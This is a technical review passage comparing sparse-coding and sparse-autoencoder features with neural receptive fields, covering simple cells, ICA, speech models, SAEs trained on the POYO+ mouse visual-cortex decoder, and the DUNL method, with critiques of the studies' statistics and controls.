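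Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report lower figures in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They also trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each sparsity level and counted a latent as stable if it appeared in all three. The stable share was 64% with 64 latents active at once, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256, where most latents hardly ever fired. SAE features therefore have no single recurrence rate. Both 2026 studies gave every seed the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think probably makes the SAEs easier to match.

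The matches are not due to chance. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. Matched latents also fired on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the two lower sparsity levels.

Recurrence also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which automated interpretability scores did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although the descriptions of those latents could still score well. In the trained model, removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned fragments of words, capitals and punctuation.

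A latent that does not recur may still reflect something real. The unstable latents from different seeds lay largely in the same lower-dimensional part of the activity space, as if each SAE had divided the same region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 almost always recurred, while those in the plane recurred in about a quarter of the SAEs.

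Orientation also occupies a plane, but the same criterion can be too loose there. Suppose two SAEs each cover the circle of orientations with eight evenly spaced latents, and the second set is rotated by a random amount relative to the first. Each latent has a counterpart within 22.5 degrees in the plane, a cosine of at least 0.92, so all eight count as recurring even though their preferred orientations can differ by up to 11 degrees. With four latents each, the cosine is still at least 0.707, and the preferred orientations can differ by up to 22.5 degrees. A study that claims particular preferred angles should compare the angles directly.

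### Repeating the recording

Training SAEs with different seeds on one neural recording doesn't change the neurons, drift or noise in the data, so every SAE may learn the same artefact. Repeating the analysis in a new session or a new animal gives stronger evidence. Two animals have no neurons in common, so researchers can't compare the directions of features learned from their recordings. They have to show both animals the same stimuli and compare the features' responses.

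Animals, and not only neurons, count towards the sample size. Take 661 neurons from two monkeys, and suppose that the values for neurons from the same monkey correlate at only 0.05. For estimating an average across monkeys, they are worth

$$\frac{661}{1 + (330.5 - 1)\times 0.05} \approx 38$$

independent neurons. The 2,048 latents of one SAE are likewise a single sample of a network, and a claim about a training method needs several networks trained that way.

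A change in the brain can also cause a failure to repeat across sessions. Hubel and Wiesel saw no change in preferred orientation over nine hours, but *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* reports changes across scanning sessions in people. The study correlated a model's fit with the number of sessions in between, and tested the correlation by shuffling the session order. A feature that matches worse in a later session may therefore have been accurate when researchers first measured it. Measuring the reference property again in the later session would help distinguish a change in the brain from a fault in the feature.

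## Features learned from natural images compared with simple cells

Researchers have compared features learned from photographs with V1 cells since the 1990s. A match provides more information about V1 than about the learning method, but the history is still useful because researchers have tested several methods against the same kind of cell, and some comparisons distinguished the methods much better than others.

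### Training on ten photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained 192 dictionary columns on about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs to strengthen fine detail, because broad gradients of brightness would otherwise dominate the squared error. The columns started from random values, and training minimized the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. An iterative search found the coefficients for each patch.

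Most of the columns turned into striped patterns with three properties of simple cells: they were localised (each covered a small part of the image patch), oriented, and bandpass (each responded to a limited range of spatial frequencies). Earlier unsupervised methods had not produced a full set of features with all three properties.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, failed the same comparison. Its components spread across the whole patch, and most did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. They looked identical to components computed from random noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies as the photographs. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and these do not capture lines and edges.

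Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known parts (single pixels, gratings or small striped patches), and it recovered the parts in each case. Because the algorithm learns other shapes when the data contain them, the stripes it learned from photographs reflect structure in the photographs.

Olshausen and Field briefly compared measurements of the columns with those of simple cells and called them reasonably similar. The columns had an average spatial frequency bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells. Three different sparsity penalties gave qualitatively the same results, so one cannot tell from the resemblance which penalty V1 might use.

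### Dictionary columns and receptive fields

A dictionary column shows what a unit adds to the reconstructed image, while a receptive field shows which parts of an image drive the unit. The two differ when columns overlap. Suppose an image is a sum of two columns $d_1$ and $d_2$, each of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The coefficient of $d_1$ is the dot product of the image with

$$\frac{d_1 - 0.6\,d_2}{0.64}.$$

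The unit's receptive field is therefore its own column minus part of its neighbour's. An overcomplete dictionary has more columns than the data have dimensions, so some of them must overlap. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined what such a dictionary would imply for V1.

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, derived an approximation for the whole dictionary. When the stimuli are weak, the receptive fields are the rows of

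$$F = (D^\top D + \beta I)^{-1}D^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ depends on the weight and shape of the sparsity penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, these rows had an overall correlation of 0.89 with the receptive fields that Olshausen had mapped in a simulated network by showing it small spots.

In their 1996 study, Olshausen and Field also mapped some of their units with spots and found receptive fields very similar in form to the dictionary columns. The two may differ in other dictionaries, so it matters which one a study compares with neurons. Sparse autoencoders have the same ambiguity, because a feature's decoder column and encoder weights can have different shapes.

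### Comparing distributions

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for linear filters whose outputs on the training data are as statistically independent as possible. In its usual form, it has as many filters as the data have dimensions and reconstructs the data exactly. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The 'Independent Components' of natural scenes are edge filters*, applied it to natural images. Some of the filters resembled both those from sparse coding and the receptive fields of simple cells. Both methods had now passed a comparison by eye, so the comparison gave no reason to prefer either.

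Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, compared distributions instead. They photographed 4,212 scenes with a calibrated camera and ran ICA many times on 18-by-18-pixel patches, typically 120,000 per run. They then compared the filters with published measurements of macaque simple cells. A high p-value in the table means a chi-squared test found no significant difference.

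| Property | Filters compared with cells | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial frequency bandwidth | Similar | > 0.26 |
| Orientation bandwidth (full width) | Similar, with peaks at 20–30° for filters and 30–40° for cells | > 0.18 |
| Length | Similar shape of distribution after rescaling | > 0.68 |
| Length divided by width | Similar | > 0.47 |
| Preferred spatial frequency | Very different | < 0.001 |

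The last row shows a mismatch in spatial frequency. Simple cells cover a wide range, while nearly all the ICA filters sat close to the finest scale that the pixels allowed. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf suspected that the mismatch arose because they had used still images, since a preliminary analysis of video produced many filters for low spatial frequencies.

The four agreements are weaker than they look. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the standard deviation across sets of images as the error bars on the ICA results. This was reasonable because a waterside landscape and a wood gave noticeably different filters, but wide error bars make a real difference between filters and cells harder to detect. They also stretched the ICA distribution of lengths to fit the cells, because the two sets of lengths had no common scale. For the ratio of length to width, they had measurements only of each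 cell's central stripe, and assumed that the whole receptive field was three times as wide. That assumption roughly fixes the number of stripes in a cell, which turned out to be the property on which the filters and cells differ most.

The study also found too many horizontal and vertical filters. Some of the excess remained when every patch was rotated by a random angle, so the square pixel grid caused part of it. *IRIS* uses random rotation to balance the orientations in its training images, but this result suggests that rotation alone may not be enough.

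### Ringach's measurement of shape

Ringach showed anaesthetised macaques a rapid sequence of gratings and estimated each simple cell's receptive field by combining the gratings that preceded its spikes. Small eye movements can ruin these maps, because a movement of a thirtieth of a degree shifts the phase of a typical fine pattern by 48 degrees. He discarded 37 of his 107 measurements because the eye might have moved, which left 70 cells.

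He fitted each map with a Gabor function, which is a striped wave that fades out from its centre:

$$h(x,y) = A\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x + \phi).$$

Here $x$ runs across the stripes and $y$ along them, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the receptive field in each direction, $f$ is the spatial frequency of the stripes, $\phi$ is their phase and $A$ is the amplitude. He then measured the width and length in units of the stripes' period:

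$$n_x = \sigma_x f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_y f.$$

These two numbers don't change if the receptive field is moved, rotated, enlarged or shifted in phase. Researchers can therefore use them to compare receptive fields measured in monkeys with features learned from image pixels, without the rescaling that van Hateren and van der Schaaf needed.

A field with a bright stripe at its centre and $n_x = n_y = 0.5$ has dark flanks 63% as strong as the centre. At the stripes' frequency, a linear unit with this field has a tuning half-width of about 22 degrees and barely responds to the orthogonal grating. With $n_x = n_y = 0.2$, the flanks are 13% as strong and the field looks like a blob. The unit then responds to the orthogonal grating about 40% as strongly as to the preferred one.

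The two fields have the same ratio of length to width, so that ratio can't be used to distinguish them. A comparison of spatial frequency bandwidths can omit the blob, because its bandwidth in octaves is undefined. The blob responds to uniform light at 86% of its maximum, so its response never falls to half the maximum on the low-frequency side.

In a plot of $n_x$ against $n_y$, the macaque cells lay roughly along a curve that started near the origin, where the blobs are. Their median distance from the origin was 0.43. Ringach added ICA filters from van Hateren's group and sparse coding fields from Olshausen to the plot. ICA filters of this kind had matched the cells on four of five properties, but here they clustered tightly at higher values of $n_x$ than most of the cells, which means they had too many stripes. The sparse coding fields were more varied, but the vast majority also had too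 many stripes, and neither method produced many blobs.

An early sign of this appeared in the 1996 averages. For a Gabor function, a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves corresponds to an $n_x$ of about 0.52, and 1.5 octaves to about 0.39. The difference seemed small in octaves, but the narrower bandwidth means about a third more stripes.

One detail, the symmetry of the receptive fields, favoured sparse coding. Sharply tuned macaque cells tended to be odd-symmetric, with a bright stripe beside a dark one and the boundary at the centre, and so did the sparse coding fields. But earlier studies of cats had found all phases equally common, so this tendency was an uncertain standard for comparison.

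The shapes of the learned features depend on the choice of images, how they are filtered and which algorithm is used. Nobody had explored these choices thoroughly, so Ringach did not conclude that sparse coding was wrong. He published his measurements as a benchmark for later models.

### How later models produced blobs

Rehn and Sommer (2007) changed the sparsity penalty. According to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023), Rehn and Sommer's model fitted Ringach's cells poorly with a soft penalty, similar to $\|z\|_1$, while a version that enforced stronger sparsity fitted them well. Under $\|z\|_1$, two coefficients of 0.5 incur the same penalty as one coefficient of 1, but if the penalty counts active units, the pair incurs twice as much. Counting active units therefore favors columns that can represent a common shape by themselves, which may be why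 the dictionary becomes more varied.

SAILnet, the Sparse and Independent Local Network of Zylberberg and colleagues, changed the learning rule. In the earlier models, adjusting one connection requires information about the receptive fields of many other units, some of them far away, and it is unclear how a synapse could obtain it. SAILnet's units communicate with spikes, and each connection changes using only information available at that synapse. According to Dodds and DeWeese (2019), in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, it learns the variety of simple-cell shapes as well as the best conventional algorithms do. (DeWeese helped to develop SAILnet.)

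Others enlarged the dictionary. With many more columns than dimensions, sparse coding learns a wider range of shapes, closer to the range in V1.

A stricter penalty, a local learning rule and a larger dictionary can each reduce the mismatch. Ringach's plot gave grounds to reject the early models, but a good fit to it does not show which of these changes, if any, corresponds to something in the brain.

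### Beyond the ℓ1 penalty

Rentzeperis and colleagues compared four penalties, training a version with each on 137 photographs from van Hateren's collection. One was the ℓ1 penalty, $\|z\|_1$. The other three penalise either the number of active units or a closer approximation to it than ℓ1. One of these, CEL0, is a continuous function designed to have the same best solutions as the exact count.

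With the same number of active units, the model with an ℓ1 penalty needed about 5,000 columns to match the reconstruction error of the model with a CEL0 penalty and 500 columns.

The four penalties differed much less in orientation tuning. With 500 columns, about twice the number of dimensions, all four gave mostly sharply tuned units, with a clear peak at low circular variance, whereas macaque cells are spread almost evenly from sharp to broad. With 2,000 columns the peaks moved towards broader tuning and CEL0's distribution became flatter, but all four still had a distinct peak. Dictionary size changed the tuning more than the choice of penalty did, as in the earlier example of a circle divided among more or fewer latents.

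Rentzeperis and colleagues conclude that the models produce a subset of V1's simple cells. They suggest that V1 might contain several groups of neurons, each with a different degree of overcompleteness, which together could cover the whole range. This is possible, but a model free to combine dictionaries of any size can fit many distributions. Also, the even spread that Ringach and colleagues measured comes from a sample that included complex cells, while these models are meant to describe simple cells.

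Their shape results disagree with Rehn and Sommer's. With 500 columns and equal reconstruction error, CEL0 learned varied shapes, including blobs with a surround of the opposite sign, and ℓ1 did not. When they made the ℓ1 version as sparse as CEL0, its shapes became just as varied, although its reconstruction error roughly tripled. Making CEL0 less sparse removed most of its variety. The number of active units therefore seems to affect the variety of shapes more than the form of the penalty does.

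Rentzeperis and colleagues then fitted Gabor functions to 119 receptive field components from macaque V1. Most of the components were round or slightly elongated, and the two less sparse models, one of them ℓ1, matched them most closely. Rehn and Sommer, however, had found that soft sparsity fitted badly. Rentzeperis and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arose because the optimisation methods differ, or because modern computers let them try a wider range of sparsity levels. Another possible reason is that they fitted the dictionary columns, while Ringach used the filters for ICA and the mapped receptive fields for sparse coding, where subtracting overlapping neighbours can add stripes.

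Both penalties could produce realistic shapes, so the paper's case for CEL0 rests on other evidence. At the sparsity level that best matched the cells, CEL0's reconstruction error was about a fifth of ℓ1's. The paper also cites estimates that communication between neurons uses 35 times as much energy as computation, which would favour a few strongly active cells over many weakly active ones.

In another test, each coding algorithm used the dictionaries learned by the others. Reconstruction error and sparsity hardly changed. Quite different dictionaries can therefore score about equally well on the same objective, so a good score can't show that a particular dictionary is the right one.

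All four versions also had more units that preferred vertical than any other orientation, and these units were the most sharply tuned. Rentzeperis and colleagues count this as agreement with V1, where more cells prefer vertical and horizontal. But the photographs came from a collection that van Hateren and van der Schaaf had already studied. They had found a similar excess and traced much of it to the pixel grid. After they corrected for the grid, the remaining preference was small compared with the variation between sets of images. Training on rotated patches would show whether the newer result has the same cause.

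### Speech as a second test

Sound tests these models on data they were not designed for. Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012), in *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, trained sparse coding on recorded speech. They converted the recordings to spectrograms, which show the power at each sound frequency over time, and cut these into pieces 216 milliseconds long. PCA reduced each piece from 6,400 numbers to 200. The biological counterpart of a learned column is a spectrotemporal receptive field, which shows the frequencies that excite or suppress a neuron, and when. Many of the measured fields came from the inferior colliculus, a midbrain structure on the pathway from the ear to the cortex.

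Few of the columns looked like the striped edge detectors learned from photographs. Some were harmonic stacks, which are evenly spaced bands like those in a voiced vowel, and others responded to the start of a sound. Carlson and colleagues considered small checkerboards of excitation and suppression the most important class because they resembled receptive fields in the inferior colliculus of gerbils and cats and in the auditory thalamus of cats. The researchers knew of no earlier theory that had predicted such patterns.

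Most of the evidence consists of selected examples of learned features and neural tuning shown side by side. The neurons often preferred higher frequencies than the model units, and the time scales differed. The neural examples also come from several species and from the midbrain, thalamus and cortex, which makes it more likely that each learned feature will resemble some neuron's tuning. Harmonic stacks, a prominent class of learned features, had not been reported in the spiking responses of the inferior colliculus, though they had been found at an earlier stage of the auditory pathway.

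One comparison covered a whole dictionary. In the inferior colliculus, neurons that follow rapid changes over time tend to be less sensitive to fine detail across frequency. A dictionary of 800 columns trained on spectrograms showed the same trade-off, but one with 100 columns trained on a more realistic model of the ear did not. The two dictionaries differed in both size and input, so this comparison alone doesn't show which difference was responsible. Carlson and colleagues found that both affected the learned shapes, while the choice between $\|z\|_0$ and $\|z\|_1$ made little difference. The less realistic model of the ear gave the better match to the brain, which is awkward for the theory.

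Dodds and DeWeese used speech to distinguish two models that learn similar features from images. They prepared photographs and speech in nearly the same way, reducing both to 200 dimensions, and trained a conventional sparse coding model and SAILnet with 2,000 dictionary columns each. They picked columns of visibly different types from the conventional model, then searched SAILnet's dictionary for the column closest in angle to each. Every column picked for images had a good match, but several types for speech, including the checkerboards, had none. Different random starts did not change this.

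Dodds and DeWeese traced part of the difference to symmetry. Speech often contains a stack of harmonics, but almost never the reverse, broadband sound with evenly spaced gaps. The activity of a harmonic-stack unit is therefore lopsided, with many values near zero and a long tail on one side. The activity of checkerboard units is less sparse and more symmetric, and SAILnet tended to learn the sparser and more lopsided features. For images, nearly all the features were about equally sparse and fairly symmetric, so this tendency had little effect.

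They then changed the models one part at a time. Allowing SAILnet to send negative spikes recovered a few of the missing features, but not the checkerboards. A conventional model restricted to positive activity still learned the checkerboards, and removing the spikes from SAILnet had no noticeable effect. The crucial difference was SAILnet's local learning rule, the main reason for preferring SAILnet as a model of the brain.

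If the checkerboards correspond to neurons in the inferior colliculus, SAILnet as it stands explains simple cells better than hearing. The evidence for that correspondence is still largely visual resemblance. Carlson and colleagues proposed fitting each class of auditory field with a mathematical function, as Ringach did with Gabor functions, so that whole distributions of shapes could be compared in the same way.

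## Sparse features from a model of mouse visual cortex recordings

Sparse coding models of photographs and speech learn without any neural data. Freeman and colleagues used neural data indirectly, by training SAEs on the activity of POYO+, a network that decodes what a mouse was seeing from recordings of its visual cortex. POYO+ was trained on labels for some properties but not others, so finding a known property in these SAEs is stronger evidence when that property was not labeled.

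### From calcium signals to 192 latents

According to *OmniMouse* (2026), a paper on larger models of brain activity, POYO+ represents each recorded neuron by a learned vector and combines that vector with the size of the neuron's calcium response. An attention layer compresses any number of these inputs into a fixed number of vectors. The network then forms a query by adding together learned vectors for the task, the recording session, and the time. A final attention layer uses the query to collect the relevant activity, and a separate linear layer for each task turns the result into a prediction.

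Freeman and colleagues took the output of POYO+'s final attention layer, which is 64 numbers for each session, task and time step. They treated every time step as a separate example and trained TopK SAEs with 192 latents. The best version kept the 20 largest latents for each example. (Reconstruction error is the only training objective in the main text, but the appendix also lists an $\|z\|_1$ penalty.) They trained the SAEs on activity for all five kinds of stimuli in the Allen Institute's survey, but analyzed only V1 and the drifting gratings, whose eight directions and five temporal frequencies make 40 conditions.

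The researchers then inserted the SAE just before the linear layers, so that POYO+ made its predictions from the reconstructed activity. The reconstruction captured 88.5% of the variance. Accuracy fell from about 45% to just over 40% for both direction and temporal frequency, where chance is 12.5% for direction and 20% for temporal frequency. The SAE therefore removed roughly 15% of the above-chance accuracy for direction and 20% for temporal frequency. The variance explained in running speed fell from about 57% to 52%. These losses are modest, but the tests on synthetic data showed that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the right latents.

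### Latents tuned to what the network had to predict

Because only a linear layer follows the SAE, each latent has a fixed effect on the prediction. POYO+ chooses the direction $c$ with the highest score

$$s_c = \beta_c + \sum_i z_i\,(w_c \cdot D_i),$$

where $D_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$, $w_c$ holds the linear layer's weights for direction $c$, and $\beta_c$ is a constant. Training with labels pushed POYO+ to make these scores separate the eight directions. The 64 numbers must therefore contain direction in a form that a linear layer can read, and any dictionary that reconstructs them well will have columns that raise some scores and lower others. A complete absence of direction-tuned latents would have been surprising, and the same is true of temporal frequency.

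To see what each latent responded to, Freeman and colleagues made an activation map with one entry for each of the 40 conditions. They began with

$$P_i(f,\theta) = \sum_n p_n(f)\,p_n(\theta)\,\frac{e^{|z_i(n)|}}{\sum_{n'} e^{|z_i(n')|}}.$$

Here $p_n(f)$ and $p_n(\theta)$ are the probabilities that POYO+ assigned to temporal frequency $f$ and direction $\theta$ on trial $n$. The fraction gives more weight to trials on which the latent was more active. The final map uses only trials on which POYO+ gave some direction or frequency a probability above 0.5, and shows the latent's average absolute activation on those trials, rescaled.

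The formula has no term for the grating the mouse saw. Suppose a latent fires exactly when POYO+ predicts 270°, and POYO+ is right 45% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other seven directions. A map based on predictions would show the latent responding only to 270°, with a direction selectivity index (DSI) of 1. But the latent would fire on 45% of the trials that showed 270° and 8% of the trials that showed each other direction, for a DSI of 0.70. The difference between the two DSIs would probably be smaller on confident trials, where POYO+ should be right more often. But a network that made confident predictions from pure noise could also produce clean maps. The maps show how a latent relates to POYO+'s output, and averaging the latent's activity over the gratings shown would have been a better measure of its tuning.

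The SAE latents were more selective than the 64 original coordinates. The median latent exceeded a threshold in 16 of the 40 conditions, compared with 36 for the median coordinate. Some of this difference comes from the method. Keeping 20 of 192 latents sets each one to zero about 90% of the time on average, while an ordinary coordinate is almost never exactly zero. A coordinate can also be strongly positive for one direction and strongly negative for another, and taking absolute values turns this into two peaks. Training an SAE with random, frozen decoder columns would show how much of the difference came from learning the columns.

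The paper's main example is a group of 14 latents that responded only to gratings drifting at 270°. The paper calls this orientation, but gratings drifting at 90° and 270° have the same orientation and differ only in direction. POYO+ has to distinguish the two directions to predict correctly, whereas neurons often distinguish them only weakly. *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* measured pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised mice. Their mean orientation selectivity index (OSI) was 0.63 and their mean direction selectivity index (DSI) was 0.34. A cell with a DSI of 0.34 responds about half as strongly to the opposite direction as to its preferred one. The example latents therefore look more like POYO+'s eight answer categories than like typical V1 neurons.

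### What the ablations show

Ablation means setting chosen latents to zero and observing how the output changes. It can reveal latents that correlate with a prediction without contributing to it. Freeman and colleagues ablated groups of latents whose maps peaked at 0°. Across twelve separately trained SAEs, accuracy fell substantially for 0° gratings and hardly changed for the other directions.

The drop follows almost directly from the arithmetic and the choice of latents. Removing latent $i$ changes the score for direction $c$ by $-z_i\,(w_c \cdot D_i)$, and the researchers chose latents that were active when POYO+ predicted 0°. The small effect on other directions is more informative, since removing latents shared between neighbouring directions would have affected those directions more.

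Freeman and colleagues say that the original activity doesn't allow such precise interventions because its coordinates mix several variables. Their argument applies only to removing whole coordinates. If we instead remove the activity along the part of $w_{0°}$ that is perpendicular to the weights for the other seven directions, the score for 0° loses that contribution and the other seven scores don't change. With eight weight vectors in 64 dimensions, such a direction normally exists, and finding it doesn't require an SAE.

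In a second ablation, the researchers removed latents linked to SST interneurons, a type of inhibitory neuron, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising recordings of these neurons fell from 0.73 to 0.56. Accuracy for VIP interneurons, another type, did not change significantly. How much information about SST survived depends on how many cell types the classifier chose from, because 0.56 is near chance for two types (0.5) but well above it for thirteen (about 0.08). The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy to latents that carry information about both SST and VIP interneurons.

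The result also depends on whether they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, which the paper does not specify. They chose these latents for their positive SST weights, so removing them would lower a fixed classifier's SST scores almost automatically. A retrained classifier could use any information left in the other latents. For both ablations, removing the same number of equally active latents chosen at random would be a useful comparison.

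### Cell type, which POYO+ never had to predict

The Allen Institute recorded from 13 Cre lines, which are strains of mice genetically modified so that only certain neurons carry the fluorescent indicator. Some lines label broad classes of excitatory neurons, while others label a single inhibitory type, such as neurons containing vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) or somatostatin (SST). POYO+ was never trained to predict the Cre line, so if the line can be identified from the model's activity, training on labels can't be the direct reason. This makes Cre line a more independent test than direction or temporal frequency.

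Freeman and colleagues trained a logistic regression to identify the Cre line from POYO+'s activity, using equal numbers of examples from each line. They tested it on sessions it hadn't seen, so it could not succeed by memorising each session. It identified the VIP and SST lines well, and did nearly as well when given the SAE latents instead. This suggests that POYO+ learned something that differs between these lines and recurs across recordings.

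Every neuron in a session comes from the same line, so a classifier could identify the line from anything that varies with it, not necessarily from how the neurons respond to gratings. In *VIP interneurons in mouse primary visual cortex selectively enhance responses to weak but specific stimuli*, Millman, Ocker and colleagues (2020) imaged VIP neurons in layer 2/3 and SST neurons in layer 4, at depths that match the survey's. VIP neurons also fire more without a stimulus and are active when the mouse runs. POYO+ might have learned similar session vectors for recordings with the same depth or overall activity, and a classifier could use these similarities to identify the line in new sessions.

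Only the classifier was trained without the test sessions. POYO+ needs a learned vector for each session, and the SAEs were trained on its activity from the full dataset. The paper's appendix says that splitting by session prevents leakage between animals, but this is true only if each mouse contributed a single grating session or all of its sessions were in the same split.

Most of this evidence also concerns POYO+ rather than the SAE, because the original activity identified the lines slightly better. The SAE is supposed to contribute single latents that respond to single lines. The paper supports this mainly with a two-dimensional plot in which VIP and SST latents form separate clusters, and it acknowledges that some latents respond to both.

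### Are VIP latents like VIP neurons?

Freeman and colleagues then tested whether the latents linked to each cell type share its tuning. Citing Millman and colleagues, they described VIP neurons as strongly tuned to direction, with inhibitory responses across a broad range of orientations, and SST neurons as less selective. They predicted that latents linked to VIP would have more and larger negative coefficients in a classifier for grating direction. In eight separately trained SAEs, the VIP latents had more negative coefficients than the SST latents, and these coefficients were larger in total and on average.

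Millman and colleagues showed mice gratings in eight directions at six contrasts from 5 to 80%. Nearly all VIP neurons responded only below 20% contrast, and only to motion from front to back or a neighbouring direction. Their responses were much stronger when the mouse was running. High-contrast gratings in any direction suppressed the activity of many VIP neurons below its spontaneous level. SST neurons instead responded at high contrast and were only weakly selective for direction.

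VIP neurons are therefore strongly tuned to direction at low contrast, and their suppression at high contrast does not depend on direction. Freeman and colleagues' premise combines these two findings. The gratings in the Allen survey have high contrast, and Millman and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that such gratings suppress VIP neurons, so one would expect VIP neurons in the data POYO+ used to carry little information about direction. *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* also found that VIP neurons were broadly tuned, with a mean OSI of 0.17 and a mean DSI of 0.16, although it recorded them under light anaesthesia.

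Negative coefficients don't measure inhibition either. A multinomial logistic regression, the kind of classifier that the paper describes, compares the scores of the eight directions, so adding the same number to all eight coefficients of a latent has no effect on its predictions. The penalty on large coefficients then makes the eight add up to zero. A latent that is active only for 0° might have a coefficient of +0.7 for 0° and −0.1 for each of the other seven. A latent that is active for every direction except 0° might have −0.7 for 0° and +0.1 for the rest. The first has seven times as many negative coefficients, while the average size of the second's is seven times as great. Neither requires a neuron that a grating inhibits. (The appendix also mentions separate yes-or-no classifiers, for which the sum need not be exactly zero, but a latent that favours one direction would still count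 against the others.)

If a latent did reproduce the suppression of VIP neurons at high contrast, its activation would fall by the same amount for all eight directions. It would not help the classifier tell the directions apart, so its coefficients would be near zero. The suppression would show only when compared with a blank screen, and the classifier has no blank category.

The three measures aren't independent, because the total is the count multiplied by the average. The count and the total also grow with the number of latents linked to a cell type. If 30 latents were linked to VIP and 20 to SST, both measures would be 50% higher for VIP even if all the latents had identical coefficients. The average doesn't grow with the number of latents, so the latents linked to VIP may really differ in how they relate to direction, but this doesn't show that the SAE recovered a known property of VIP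 neurons.

A closer test would use the tuning curves of the VIP and SST neurons themselves, which can be computed from the survey's recordings. Researchers would measure the latents' responses to the same gratings separately in VIP and SST sessions, include the blank trials, and check whether the latents show the same suppression as the neurons.

### The study's controls

Freeman and colleagues' study has several standard controls. The mice saw the gratings in random order, which prevents slow drift from being mistaken for tuning. The cell-type classifier had balanced classes and separate test sessions. The main comparisons used eight or twelve SAEs, though all were trained on the same POYO+ network and recordings. The paper doesn't report how often individual latents recurred.

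The statistical test for linking a latent to a cell type is too lenient. The researchers repeatedly drew time points at random, refitted the classifier and counted how often a latent's coefficient had the opposite sign from its average. They reported this fraction as a two-sided p-value, which should be twice as large. At the appendix's threshold of 0.05, an irrelevant latent would therefore pass about 10% of the time, so about 19 of the 192 latents would pass by chance. At the main text's threshold of 0.01, about four would.

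Even these figures assume that time points are independent, but all the time points in a session share one Cre line. Each draw of time points from the whole dataset includes nearly every session, so the test can't detect when a link depends on a single unusual session. Drawing whole sessions, or better still whole mice, would fix this. Shuffling the Cre labels among mice and repeating the entire analysis would show how large a difference between VIP and SST latents to expect by chance.

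The study has no untrained control like the one Heap and colleagues used for language models, and no comparison with a simpler method, such as principal or independent component analysis of the 64 numbers. The missing comparison may matter because *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) found that SAEs were no better than simple baselines at recovering known features in another kind of biological data.

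### DUNL and its known events

Other researchers have fitted sparse models to recordings directly, without a network like POYO+ in between. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, published in the journal Neuron, introduced deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL). Its features are response shapes that unfold over time, called kernels. The average activity of a neuron is

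$$\mu(t) = g\Big(a + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(h_k * x_k)(t)\Big),$$

where $a$ is a baseline, $h_k$ is a kernel, and $x_k$ is a code that is zero except at the moments when an event of type $k$ occurs. The symbol $*$ means that a copy of the kernel starts at each event, scaled by the size of the code. The function $g$ converts the sum to a suitable scale, such as a firing rate. DUNL's encoder carries out the successive steps of a search for the codes, and it uses the same kernels as the decoder, which avoids the ambiguity between encoder and decoder weights in an ordinary SAE. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL as a convolutional sparse autoencoder.

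Tolooshams and colleagues tested the method on data with different amounts of known structure:

| Data | What DUNL received besides the activity | Known structure it did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated spikes from two kinds of event | Number of kernels | Kernel shapes, event times and strengths |
| Thalamus of anaesthetised rats during 16 whisker movements | One kernel, at most 18 events | Times of the movements |
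| Spikes of 40 mouse dopamine neurons | Cue and reward times, three kernels | Size of each reward |
| Calcium signals of 56 mouse dopamine neurons | Cue and reward times, four kernels with fixed signs | Size of each reward |
| Spikes of 770 neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex | Times of odour pulses, one kernel per neuron | None |

On the simulated spikes, DUNL recovered the kernels and events. The whisker experiment was a stricter test because the data came from a real brain and the researchers knew when each movement had happened. An event counted as correct if it fell within 10 milliseconds of the true time. By this measure, DUNL made fewer errors than an algorithm that found peaks in the smoothed spikes. Its kernel also suggested that the neurons respond to whisker speed, as earlier studies had found. However, the limit of 18 events gave DUNL a strong indication of how many to detect.

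Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to rewards, and earlier work had proposed that the response has an early part for how noticeable the reward is and a later part for its value. The researchers gave DUNL two kernels for the reward because of this proposal, so finding two components isn't evidence for it. But they didn't give it the reward sizes, and one component's strength barely changed with reward size while the other's rose. The component that rose also tracked reward size better than a spike count over the 600 milliseconds after the reward. The advantage was clear for unexpected rewards and borderline for expected ones ($p = 0.05$). It remained when the researchers chose the best starting time for the count.

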